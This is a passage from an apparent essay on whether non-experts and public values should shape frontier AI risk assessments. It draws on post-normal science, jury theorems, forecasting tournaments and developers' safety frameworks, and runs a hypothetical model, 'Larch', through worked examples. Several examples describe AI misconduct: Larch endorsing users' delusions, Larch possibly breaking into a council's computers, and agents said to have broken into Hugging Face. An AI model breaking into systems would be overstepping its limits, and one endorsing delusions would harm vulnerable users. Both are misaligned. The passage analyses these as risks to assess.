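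Early in 2010, before those inquiries reported, Ravetz published an essay on Watts Up With That, a blog popular with people who doubt mainstream climate science. In the essay, *Climategate*, Ravetz (2010) accused leading researchers of practising "evangelical science" and welcomed the sceptical bloggers as extended peers. The bloggers met the 1993 standards for extended peers because they had a stake in the cost of climate policy and a keen interest in whether official statements were sound. The emails also fit the definition of extended facts, because they were official information that someone had published unofficially.

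Many of the bloggers didn't want to be called extended peers. Curry (2012), in *Special issue on postnormal climate science*, reports that Ravetz "got hammered" on the site. Curry, a climate scientist, told the readers of her own blog that they were extended peers too. The columnist James Delingpole attacked the theory from the sceptics' side in the *Spectator*, a British magazine. The headline of Delingpole (2010), *‘Post-normal science’ is perfect for climate demagogues*, also includes the words "it isn't science at all". A year later, Ravetz helped to organise a workshop in Lisbon on reconciliation in the climate debate. Curry (2011), in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation*, doubted that mainstream researchers and sceptical bloggers had ever had normal relations to restore.

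According to Curry, the reaction led Ravetz to distinguish post-normal situations from post-normal practice. This distinction helps a little, because someone can agree that climate policy involves uncertain facts and high stakes without accepting any particular blogger as a reviewer. But it doesn't settle whom to accept. The 1993 paper had already considered whether people who ignore all evidence against their case are legitimate members of the community. Its answer was that science has always contained such people, and that a shared commitment to integrity has kept up the quality of the work. An open blog can't rely on everyone sharing that commitment.

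It would be better to judge the objections than the people who make them. If a blogger finds an arithmetic error in a temperature record, the scientists should correct it, whatever he thinks about carbon taxes. If an independent check shows that he was mistaken, they can say so once and move on. They should consider and answer his objection, but he gets no vote on how much the planet has warmed. The IPCC similarly requires its writing teams to consider outside reviewers' comments, but not to accept them. This still takes time, and a determined group could overwhelm a small team with thousands of objections, so the organisers would need a way to prioritise the ones that could change a conclusion.

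### Does frontier AI meet the four conditions?

Claudia Amodio, a legal scholar at Ferrara University, thinks that AI meets all four. *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (Amodio, 2025) covers AI in general, so whether frontier models meet all four is a separate question.

The facts are uncertain for the worst harms. Amodio describes them as "zero-infinity" risks, where the probability seems close to zero and the damage close to limitless. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate that probability. It is much easier to measure how often Larch endorses a delusion in a test. The stakes also vary, from an epidemic to an unauthorised login on a council's computer.

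The disputes over values are mostly about how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit. Everyone agrees that an artificial epidemic would be terrible. Amodio cites the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as an example, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration calling for AI to be, among other things, open, inclusive and safe.

Urgency is the weakest fit. Larch chose its eight-week deadline, whereas the sea will rise whether or not anyone is ready. Competition and the spread of similar models do create some real pressure, but lack of time is a poor reason for a company to leave people out when it set the deadline itself.

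Frontier AI as a whole is therefore close to post-normal, but many of the questions within an assessment are not. Funtowicz and Ravetz's nested zones allow for this. Calling the whole subject post-normal doesn't determine who should check any particular number.

Amodio mainly criticizes the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into levels of risk and relies heavily on technical standards to spell out its requirements. She argues that this treats deep uncertainty as something companies can measure and certify. The committees that write the standards invite consumer groups and trade unions, but industry has far more staff and money to spend on the work. Amodio wants to bring extended peer communities into the process. She points to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, which is piloting a method for assessing readiness for AI in a first group of 50 countries. The pilot's steering committees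 include people from government, business, academia and civil society. The method resembles what Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed, but that isn't evidence that it produces more accurate assessments.

Extended peer review also doesn't resolve Amodio's complaint about corporate influence. Technology companies have a large stake in AI standards, so they count as extended peers under the 1993 definition. Collins and Evans's test wouldn't exclude them either, because they employ many of the relevant experts. Reducing their influence would take other measures, such as paying consumer groups to attend and requiring everyone to disclose conflicts of interest.

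In 1993, Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted to include those with a stake, but in a 2020 chapter that Amodio quotes, they include "all who have a concern for the issue", which would cover anyone who cares enough to comment. Amodio also cites their 2025 article to support the view that the most urgent questions are about whose perspectives and values are recognized. That may well be true, but it is closer to Fiorino's normative reason for participation than to their original promise of better science.

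Amodio ends with the people who label training data and moderate content, a group both theories would include. They work closer to AI systems than almost anyone outside the engineering teams, but they rarely have any authority over how those systems are governed. They have a stake in the outcome, and many have probably seen a model fail thousands of times.

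## When does adding non-experts make a group's estimate more accurate?

A data labeller who has watched a model fail thousands of times could improve an assessment in three ways. She might know a fact that the specialists don't, such as a kind of request that reliably confuses the model. She might notice a mistake in their work. Or, even without special knowledge, she might make different mistakes from theirs, so averaging the answers would partly cancel the errors.

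A single person can supply a new fact or spot an error, and the rest of the group can check it. Mistakes cancel out only if some people's estimates are too high and others' are too low, which nobody can tell from a single answer.

Adding a non-expert to look for errors is fairly safe. Suppose each of three specialists has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw in Larch's assessment. If they look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Adding an outsider who has a 10% chance of noticing it raises that to 69%. If the specialists share a blind spot, so that their combined chance is still 30%, the same outsider raises it to 37%. She may waste some time on false alarms, but she can't make the group less likely to notice the flaw. Lay people have found real errors in assessments of other technical risks. However, if the group reaches its estimate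 by voting, adding someone with poor judgment can make the estimate less accurate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each of the n members has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, and their votes are independent. For an odd number of voters:

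P(majority is right) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n/2

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. For example, the majority of a group of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

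The group also has to be large if each person is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority vote is more than 80% accurate with 71 voters who are each right 55% of the time, but it takes 1,771 voters if each is right 51% of the time. On some questions, most untrained people are probably right less than half the time. If the company asked the public whether 9 successes in 60 versus 6 in 60 proves that Larch helps novices, many would wrongly say yes because 9 is more than 6.

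The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, which is rarely true when non-experts join experts. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two non-experts who are each right 55% of the time lowers the group's accuracy to 84.7%. Two non-experts would improve the result only if each were right more than two-thirds of the time. If each were right 55% of the time, it would take roughly 120 of them to improve on the three specialists alone.

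The organisers could avoid the damage by weighting the votes. The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives each specialist here about seven times the weight of a newcomer. The two newcomers could then never change the result, so including them would not affect the group's accuracy. In practice, organisers seldom know anyone's accuracy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that proxies such as a university degree may mislead. The entry also notes that the problem disappears if organisers draw the whole group at random, because the members of a bigger group are then no less accurate on average. This is a reason to prefer a mini-public of 100 to one of 20, provided its members are better than a coin toss, but not to add its votes to those of the specialists.

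Independence is probably the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops people copying each other, but their mistakes can still coincide because they relied on the same evidence or learned the same methods. If there is a 15% chance that the company's tests mislead everyone who relies on them, a thousand specialists who do so will be wrong at least about 15% of the time, however carefully they vote. An outsider with separate evidence could help, but a hundred outsiders who all watched the same television report would add little more than one of them.

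### Two outsiders and a 12% estimate

Risk assessors usually need a number, not a yes or no. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised an equation for this case that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − average of (each estimate − average estimate)²

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is how wrong the members are individually, and the last term is the variance, which measures how much they disagree. For a given level of individual error, a group whose members disagree more has a more accurate average.

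Suppose three of the company's specialists estimate the chance that Larch will break into someone else's computer during a year's work for a small town council. They say 10%, 12% and 14%. The woman who maintains the council's computers says 40%, and the retired bus driver says 60%. Adding these two answers raises the average from 12% to 27.2%.

| | Specialists only | With the two outsiders |
|---|---|---|
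| Average estimate | 12% | 27.2% |
| Variance | 2.7 | 388.2 |
| Average individual squared error, if the truth is 30% | 326.7 | 396.0 |
| Group's squared error, if the truth is 30% | 324.0 | 7.8 |
| Average individual squared error, if the truth is 10% | 6.7 | 684.0 |
| Group's squared error, if the truth is 10% | 4.0 | 295.8 |

If the truth is 30%, the outsiders reduce the group's error from 18 percentage points to less than 3. Their answers are, on average, further from the truth than the specialists', but they are wrong in the opposite direction, so the errors partly offset each other. If the truth is 10%, the outsiders increase the error from 2 points to more than 17. They help whenever the truth is above 19.6%, which is halfway between the specialists' average and the whole group's average.

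The equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of numbers, so nobody can use it to decide whom to invite without already having some idea of the truth. The variance is 388.2 whether the outsiders make the estimate more accurate or less. The equation also treats every disagreement as error around one true value, which fits badly when raters disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is offensive.

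The company could take the median instead, which rises only from 12% to 14%. This protects well against a wild guess, but it also discards most of the information a well-informed outsider could add.

It would be much better to ask the outsiders for their reasons, because averaging gives 27.2% whether those reasons are right or wrong. The bus driver says 60% because he has read about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The woman says 40% because council staff keep passwords in shared documents, and the company's simulated offices had few of them. The specialists can check her claim. If they visit ten councils and find such documents in eight, they might revise their estimates to 25%, 28% and 31%, an average of 28%. If they find none, they can stay at 12%.

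### Can diversity beat ability?

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a stronger claim in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated solvers that search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 11. It tries these steps in turn, moves whenever one leads to a higher number, and stops when none does. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and they continue until none of them can find a higher number.

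Hong and Page scored each solver individually, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten chosen at random. The random group averaged about 94.5 out of 100, and the group of top solvers about 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they stopped in the same places.

Something similar could happen with Larch. Suppose it has 15 serious failures in conversations about delusions. One psychiatrist finds nine of them. A second also finds nine, but eight are the same, so together they find ten. The peer support worker finds only four, but three of those are new, so he and the first psychiatrist find 12. He is therefore the better person to add to the first psychiatrist, even though he finds the fewest failures alone.

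The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that nobody can know in advance which way of thinking will help with a political problem, so a society should include everyone in the deliberation, or a random sample if there are too many people, rather than select the cleverest. She would follow deliberation with a majority vote, partly because of jury theorems. Her argument is about knowledge and doesn't depend on valuing fairness.

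Hong and Page published a theorem alongside their simulation. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued that the theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Hong and Page draw solvers from a limited number of types, so when the pool is large enough, the ten "best" solvers are all of one type and stop exactly where one of them would alone. Hong and Page also assume that for every stopping place short of the best answer, some solver can improve on it, so a large enough random group must outperform the ten best. Thompson concluded that the theorem has little mathematical content and can't support claims about real groups of people.

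Thompson's objection seems right about the theorem. The simulation doesn't depend on copies in this way, but the numbers on its rings are random, so a solver's success on one ring poorly predicts its success on the next, and the "best" solvers aren't really experts. Grim, Singer and colleagues tested this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Democracy* (2019) by making the rings less random. On smoother rings, where skill can carry over, the groups of best solvers often won.

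In Hong and Page's model, solvers can also always tell which of two solutions is better. This is nearly true when the council's technician demonstrates an unauthorised login, since everyone can see that it worked. But nobody can look up the true probability of an artificial epidemic to check whether 2% is a more accurate estimate than 1%. Landemore's argument therefore gives decent support to having a diverse group search for failures, but very little to having one vote on such a probability.

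### Why groups overlook what one member knows

An outsider with useful knowledge still has to get the group to use it. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president, written so that one candidate was clearly the best overall. In some groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In others, each member saw only some of his good points, although the four together had the complete description. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him.

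Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has about an 87% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6⁴), compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to arrive with a favourite option and talk about the facts that support it.

The finding has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. These experiments probably exaggerate how much accuracy groups lose by ignoring information that only one member has, because the researchers make sure that the unshared facts are both true and decisive, whereas in a real assessment a claim that only one person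 makes is sometimes wrong.

Even so, the peer support worker may not share what he knows in a room with nine engineers, and he may be the only one there who knows that a delusion can take months to develop. One possible remedy is to tell everyone at the start who knows about what. In experiments by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), groups brought up more of the unshared information when members knew each other's areas of expertise. The chair could also ask him for his evidence in writing before the meeting.

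### Do the public's forecasts correct the experts'?

There is only weak evidence that public guesses would improve expert forecasts about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

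Combining forecasts did improve accuracy within the tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But these participants already forecast fairly well. The public's answers on extreme risks can also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another. Averaging either estimate with an expert's would produce a number that mostly reflects how the question was asked.

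The experts have a poor record of forecasting AI progress too. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

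Experts have also underestimated AI progress in more recent surveys. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

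Non-experts mostly expect slower AI progress than experts do, so adding them usually won't correct expert forecasts that are too slow. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. An equal average of the first two is 2029, and including the public moves it to almost 2032. If progress continues to outrun expert predictions, including the public would make the estimate less accurate.

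All three groups were also too cautious about the near future. When the survey began, the longest tasks that AI could complete at that rate took a person about 1.5 hours. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's two answers are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that the figure would double in eight months and then take more than ten years to rise from 3 hours to 8.

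These results are a good reason not to add public guesses about AI progress to an expert average. They are much weaker evidence about people with relevant experience, since nobody asked the council's technician about her own network. A good forecasting record may not be enough to decide whom to trust on catastrophes, because FRI found no significant correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

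### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used estimates only from experts. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Using the Delphi method, they answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Each person estimated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

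This design addresses some problems of ordinary meetings. The experts gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's, which keeps those answers more independent. They also wrote down their reasons, so an argument known to one person could reach everyone without anyone having to compete for speaking time. But the method can't supply a fact that nobody on the panel knows or correct a mistake they all share.

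The expert panel estimated that, if companies and governments add no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Its estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. The definition of "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss above $100 billion, a much lower bar than the one in FRI's tournament. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

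Adding ordinary members of the public wouldn't obviously fix this, because their estimates of extreme risks depend so much on wording. Adding superforecasters might be a better use of the same money. The case for adding affected people is stronger in another part of the study, where experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable for nearly all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely a factual matter that better evidence could resolve, and users and their families have some of that evidence.

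The ratings for overreliance and unsafe use of AI are a good place to look for information that non-experts could add. That risk ranked 20th out of 24 for severity when experts in the subject rated it, but eighth when the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most. The wider panel may have been reacting to news stories, or the severity scale may not have measured something they cared about. People who have recovered from chatbot delusions, and their relatives, could help determine which explanation is right.

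## Which parts of a risk assessment depend on value judgements?

If the experts' severity scale did leave out something they cared about, better data would not have fixed the omission. Someone has to decide whether a year lost to a delusion counts as severe, and two people who agree on every fact about chatbots could decide differently. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about how much technical work depends on such value judgements. If much of it does, specialists who assess a risk alone are also settling questions on which they have no special authority.

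### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists must make value judgements in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

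In Larch's laboratory trial, a routine statistical convention can settle this question without anyone noticing. Researchers usually report an effect only if chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If Larch really doubled novices' success rate, from 10% to 20%, a trial with 60 people in each group would pass that test only about a third of the time. The assessors would be accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and about a 67% chance of missing a real danger. People trying to prevent an epidemic would have little reason to choose that balance, though it may suit journal editors who want to avoid publishing false discoveries.

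Heather Douglas, another philosopher, found the same problem at earlier steps. Her examples in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) include research on whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, causes cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Pathologists judging a borderline slide risk exaggerating the danger if they count it as cancer and understating it if they don't.

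Larch's assessors also have to judge borderline cases. In 1,000 short test conversations, Larch plainly endorses a delusion in 150. In another 60, it says something like "that must feel very real to you", which one reader might take as kindness and another as agreement. The endorsement rate is 15% or 21%, depending on whether assessors count those 60 replies as endorsements.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not replace evidence. On this view, the company can insist on a larger trial before it calls Larch safe, because people could die if it is wrong. But it should not call Larch safe because the release would be profitable, and a campaigner should not call it dangerous out of dislike for the company.

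### A rule for releasing a model

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that Larch will cause a particular harm if the company releases it, such as disabling a hospital's computers. Let H be the cost of that harm, and D the cost of delaying a model that would have been harmless. Releasing Larch has an expected cost of p × H. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because the delay is needless only if Larch is harmless. The company should withhold Larch if the first cost is larger:

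p × H > (1 − p) × D

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

Withhold if p > D / (D + H)

Suppose the specialists put the probability of the harm at 4%. A hospital manager thinks the harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay. A man who hopes Larch will speed up research on his daughter's illness thinks it would be only nine times as bad.

| | Hospital manager | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless delay | 1 | 1 |
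| Cost of the harm | 99 | 9 |
| Threshold | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of releasing at 4% | 3.96 | 0.36 |
| Expected cost of withholding at 4% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Decision | Withhold | Release |

They accept the same 4% estimate but reach opposite decisions. Further testing won't resolve their disagreement unless it moves the estimate below 1%, where both would release Larch, or above 10%, where both would withhold it. Their different values affect the decision only when the estimate is between those thresholds.

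The rule assumes that withholding Larch prevents the harm. If there is an even chance that a competitor's model would cause it anyway, the thresholds rise to about 2% and 18%. The rule also requires comparing a disabled hospital and a delayed treatment on a single scale, which some people would refuse to do.

### Can specialists just report the probability?

The calculation suggests a division of labour in which specialists supply the 4% and somebody else supplies the 99 or the 9. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed something like this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can give each one a probability and let decision-makers work out what to do. He also pointed out that one finding may affect many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence could suit them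 all. For example, a company, a hospital and an insurer could all use the same estimate for Larch but have different amounts to lose.

Rudner had already rejected this idea. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. This may be true of private beliefs, but the company's published estimate also depends on decisions such as how to count the 60 borderline replies.

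Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) updates Jeffrey's proposal. Betz thinks scientists can hedge their claims until those claims are beyond reasonable doubt. For example, Larch's assessors could report that the endorsement rate is "between 15% and 21%, depending on how one counts ambiguous replies". Almost nobody could dispute that statement, whatever their values.

Betz's advice would improve many AI assessments, but an assessment contains hundreds of such choices. If the assessors hedged all of them, they might say that the probability of harm is between 0.1% and 30%, which would be honest but useless to the hospital manager. They have to decide which doubts to mention, and that depends partly on which mistakes they think matter. A workable compromise is to report the choices that could change a decision. If counting the ambiguous replies would move an estimate from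 4% to 5%, a footnote is enough. But the hospital manager needs to know if it would move the estimate from 0.8% to 1.2%, because that would cross her threshold.

### Values that enter before anyone estimates anything

Assessors make a value judgement when they choose which outcomes to estimate the probability of, however accurate their estimates are. The EU's Code makes it optional to assess risks to public mental health, so a developer could follow it carefully without estimating how many users will develop delusions.

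Defining severe harm also requires a value judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A biological attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

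Each definition also implies an exchange rate between lives and money. Taken literally, xAI's equates one death with $10 million of damage, and OpenAI's equates one death or grave injury with about $100 million. The companies may not have meant to put a price on a life, but an assessor who uses either definition to decide which scenarios to study is relying on that price, and expertise in virology cannot show which one is right.

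Assessors also have to weigh who is harmed. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. Suppose Larch causes 500 psychiatric admissions a year among people prone to delusions, but prevents 600 among lonely people who find it comforting. The company could release it under this principle, but the 500 might fairly object that they are being harmed for somebody else's benefit. There is a similar imbalance in AI risks generally, since the panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the most responsibility for addressing these risks to developers and governments, not to the users and members of the public who are most vulnerable to them.

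### The WHO and the word "pandemic"

Holding a public vote on every borderline slide would be impractical, so it matters which value judgements most need public input. Cairns examines this question in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*, using the World Health Organization's 2009 response to swine flu.

In 2003, the WHO's guidance said that a flu pandemic involves a new virus and "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". Scientists identified the swine flu virus, H1N1, in March 2009. It was clearly new and spreading fast, but nobody yet knew how deadly it was. In May, the WHO dropped the words about deaths and illnesses from its guidance, and in June it declared a pandemic. Many governments had prepared emergency plans for such a declaration, expecting the deadlier kind of pandemic that the earlier guidance described.

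H1N1 turned out to be mild overall. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, complained that the WHO had removed severity from its criteria for a pandemic. The WHO replied that it had changed only a description, not a definition. The decision to declare a pandemic lay with the WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of 15 experts who met in private. Representatives of the member states met that May, but their discussion of pandemics was about sharing virus samples and access to vaccines, not about what the word "pandemic" should mean.

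Cairns separates two decisions in the H1N1 case. One was how much evidence to require before acting against the virus, which involves inductive risk. The other was how to define "pandemic" in general, which involves what Cairns calls "ontic risk", the risk of choosing a bad category. He compares the first decision to a jury's work and the second to a legislature's. Jurors decide whether the evidence shows that someone committed slander, and they shouldn't consult public opinion about the defendant. But they can't change the definition of slander to get the verdict they want. Elected legislators write that definition, so the public has some control over verdicts without voting on them.

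On this view, the public should have a say in the general definitions, and experts can then apply them to particular cases. This would take much less of scientists' time than consulting the public about everything. It would also stop an organisation from rewriting a category in the middle of an emergency to fit the current case. Larch's company would do much the same if it decided what "meaningful help to a novice" meant after seeing that 9 of 60 novices had succeeded.

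Cairns's analogy probably supports more public input than he asks for. Juries apply an existing standard of proof. Criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in every case because societies have decided that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The weights that the release rule gives to missed harms and needless delays are a general standard of the same kind, and a government could set them before anyone has tested a particular model. So there is a good case for direct public input on which harms to assess, what counts as severe, and how bad a missed harm is compared with a needless delay. Specialists can still judge the ambiguous replies, provided they publish how they counted them.

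Philosophers disagree about how to find out what the public values. Cairns contrasts Andrew Schroeder, who thinks scientists can often use existing data on what most people want, with Zeynep Pamuk, who wants a representative jury of citizens to question opposing experts. Schroeder's approach is cheaper, but Cairns worries that it would neglect minorities. This is a serious drawback for Larch, because people prone to psychosis are a small minority and bear most of the risk from its replies to delusions.

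### Is dread a mistake?

Public input could make decisions worse if people's views about risk are mostly mistaken. The best-known evidence comes from *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic's summary of a decade of research. In one study, he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while risk experts ranked it 20th.

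The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The other groups gave weight to things a death count leaves out. They rated a hazard as riskier if they dreaded it, if it could kill many people at once, if those exposed couldn't control it, or if the people in danger weren't the ones who benefited. They also worried more about new and poorly understood hazards.

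One can read this as a list of errors. Dread draws attention to vivid, rare events and away from more ordinary ones that kill more people. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. A government that spent its safety budget according to dread would save fewer lives than it could. Fear of a new technology can also fade as people get used to it, which suggests that some of it was never a considered judgement.

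But the students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list even though they thought it killed the fewest people in an ordinary year, so ignorance of the death toll can't explain their ranking. They were worried about a possible disaster. Part of their disagreement with the experts was still factual, because many of them expected a disaster to be far deadlier than the experts did. The rest looks more like a different view of what makes a risk bad.

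Suppose Larch has two possible harms. The first is 50 separate deaths a year among people who chose to use it. The second is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 50,000 people, most of whom have never heard of Larch. Both average 50 deaths a year, so someone who counts only expected deaths should be indifferent between them. The retired bus driver has the arithmetic right but thinks the epidemic is worse, because its victims had no choice and whole families would die together.

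Assessors can separate errors from values by giving people the facts and asking again. If the bus driver changes his mind when he learns that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 10, his first answer rested on a factual error. If he understands the figures and still prefers the first harm, the assessors have no technical grounds for overruling him. They should also keep his preference out of their probability estimates. An assessor who quietly raises the estimate for the epidemic because it is dreadful misreports the evidence, and anyone who then gives extra weight to dread will count it twice.

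### How developers set thresholds

In some older industries, public bodies publish numbers for acceptable risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A common rule is to reduce risks between two such limits as far as reasonably practicable. In American aviation, the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

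Frontier AI developers have nothing comparable. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high. Most companies relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. Every developer except Google DeepMind scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on the level of risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning published research and industry forums.

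Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does, against a standard taken from industries with decades of accident data. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its policy. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding about public input, because a company that had consulted the public would have good reason to say so. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises the same practice more sharply, arguing that AI technologists have taken over a decision that should be made through democratic deliberation.

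A vague threshold makes the value judgement hard to see. If Larch's company decides that 9 successes against 6 isn't "meaningful", outsiders can't tell whether it doubts the result or is willing to accept a larger risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that stating an acceptable level of risk in advance would make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company could produce an artificially low estimate to get under the limit. The paper therefore recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

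The EU's Code requires a safety margin to account for some of the unreliability, though Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave it out. The size of the margin is partly a value judgement. If Larch's company adopted the father's 10% threshold but tripled its 4% estimate to allow for dangers its tests had missed, the estimate would rise to 12% and the company would withhold the model.

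Developers also often compare a new model with their previous one or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let the total risk rise unnoticed. If each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point to the risk and the company considers each increase acceptable, it will have accepted a five-point increase that it might have refused in a single step.

### How much AI risk would the public accept?

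Researchers have begun to ask people directly about these value judgements. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, combined a survey of 166 experts with a public consultation in 2024. In a survey of 933 Australians reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

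These answers imply a very low threshold. Someone who would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk treats a catastrophe as at least as bad as about 222 years of delay (10 ÷ 0.045). With D = 1 and H = 222, the release rule gives a threshold of 1/223, or about 0.45%. That person should want a one-year delay for any model with a higher chance than this of causing a catastrophe, if the delay would prevent it.

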